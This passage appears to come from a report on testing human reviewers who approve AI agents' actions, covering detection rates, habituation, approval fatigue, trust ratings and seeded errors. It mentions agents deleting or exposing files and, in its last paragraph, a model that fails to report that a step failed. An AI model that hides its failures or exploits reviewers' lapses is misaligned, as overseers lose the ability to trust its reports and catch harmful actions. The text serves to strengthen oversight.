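Repeated cases can also change how people behave. Participants in the programming study caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. They caught 12 of 24 defects when the task just before had contained an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the obvious failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, these results are another reason to report each reviewer's first harmful action separately.

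The kind of error may matter more than who reviews it. Among the 35 people in the programming study with two usable results, the published totals imply that six caught both defects, 16 caught one and 13 caught neither. If everyone had the same 40% chance of catching each defect, the expected numbers would be about six, 17 and 13. Differences between people therefore seem to have had little effect on the pattern. Detection rates for the six defects, however, ranged from 8% to 75%. But the sample is small, and advanced programmers caught 57% of defects while beginners caught 17%, so a developer cannot ignore differences between reviewers.

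If 29 reviewers all stop the same easy harmful action, the developer has learned only about that action. A claim about harmful actions in general requires testing many kinds, such as deleting data, sending it to the wrong person and weakening a security setting. The developer should draw them from incident reports and expert analysis, and include some that nobody on the design team has seen. Even then, the 90% figure applies only to actions like those in the trial.

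### The rest of the evidence package

A reviewer who rejects every action would miss nothing and pass the trial, so the developer also needs to limit how many legitimate actions reviewers may reject. It has to keep the share of harmful actions in the trial low enough that detection isn't unrealistically easy.

The trial must also reflect how customers use the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or exposing files. In 80 of them, users had allowed the agent to act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but did not make clear how it would affect the files. If reviewers stop 95% of the harmful actions they see, but customers switch off approval for a tenth of harmful actions, reviewers will stop 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of all harmful actions. The developer should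 either prevent customers from switching off approval or count the harmful actions that bypass it as misses.

Workload, awareness and trust scores can help explain why reviewers miss harmful actions. Suppose reviewers miss four of 61 harmful actions, two more than the plan allows. If three of the four misses occurred during the busiest hour and the reviewers responsible rated time pressure above 80, the developer could reduce the number of requests and run the trial again. If the reviewers had plenty of time but wrongly believed that the tests covered refunds, a clearer display might help. If they understood the risk but assumed that the agent had dealt with it, separate trust and distrust ratings could support that explanation. In each case, a new trial has to show that the change reduced the number of misses, because better scores alone would not show this.

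Once customers are using the agent, the company can use the scores to spot changes between trials. The three-item trust scale from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* is short enough to use every week. A company could combine it with a workload rating and one question about how thoroughly the reviewer checked, then compare each reviewer's answers with their earlier ones. If a reviewer's trust rose steadily while their reported thoroughness fell, the company would have reason to test detection again.

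Reviewers' behaviour can also change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of submissions in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers may have become less careful, but the agents' code may also have improved, and approval rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Reviews also took longer, perhaps because of a growing backlog.

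Seeded errors in live work can show whether reviewers' detection rate has fallen. The company could insert ten harmless imitations of harmful actions each month, with a technical block in case a reviewer approves one, and investigate whenever reviewers miss three or more. If the true detection rate is still 90%, this check will raise a false alarm in about 7% of months. If the rate has fallen to 60%, the check has an 83% chance of detecting the fall in the first month. A fall to 80% would take longer to detect, with only a 32% chance each month.

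A new model needs a new trial before release, using harmful actions that reflect the ways that model fails. Suppose the old model mostly deleted the wrong files, while the new one more often doesn't report that a step failed. Reviewers who stopped 29 out of 29 deletions have not yet shown that they will notice an unreported failure.
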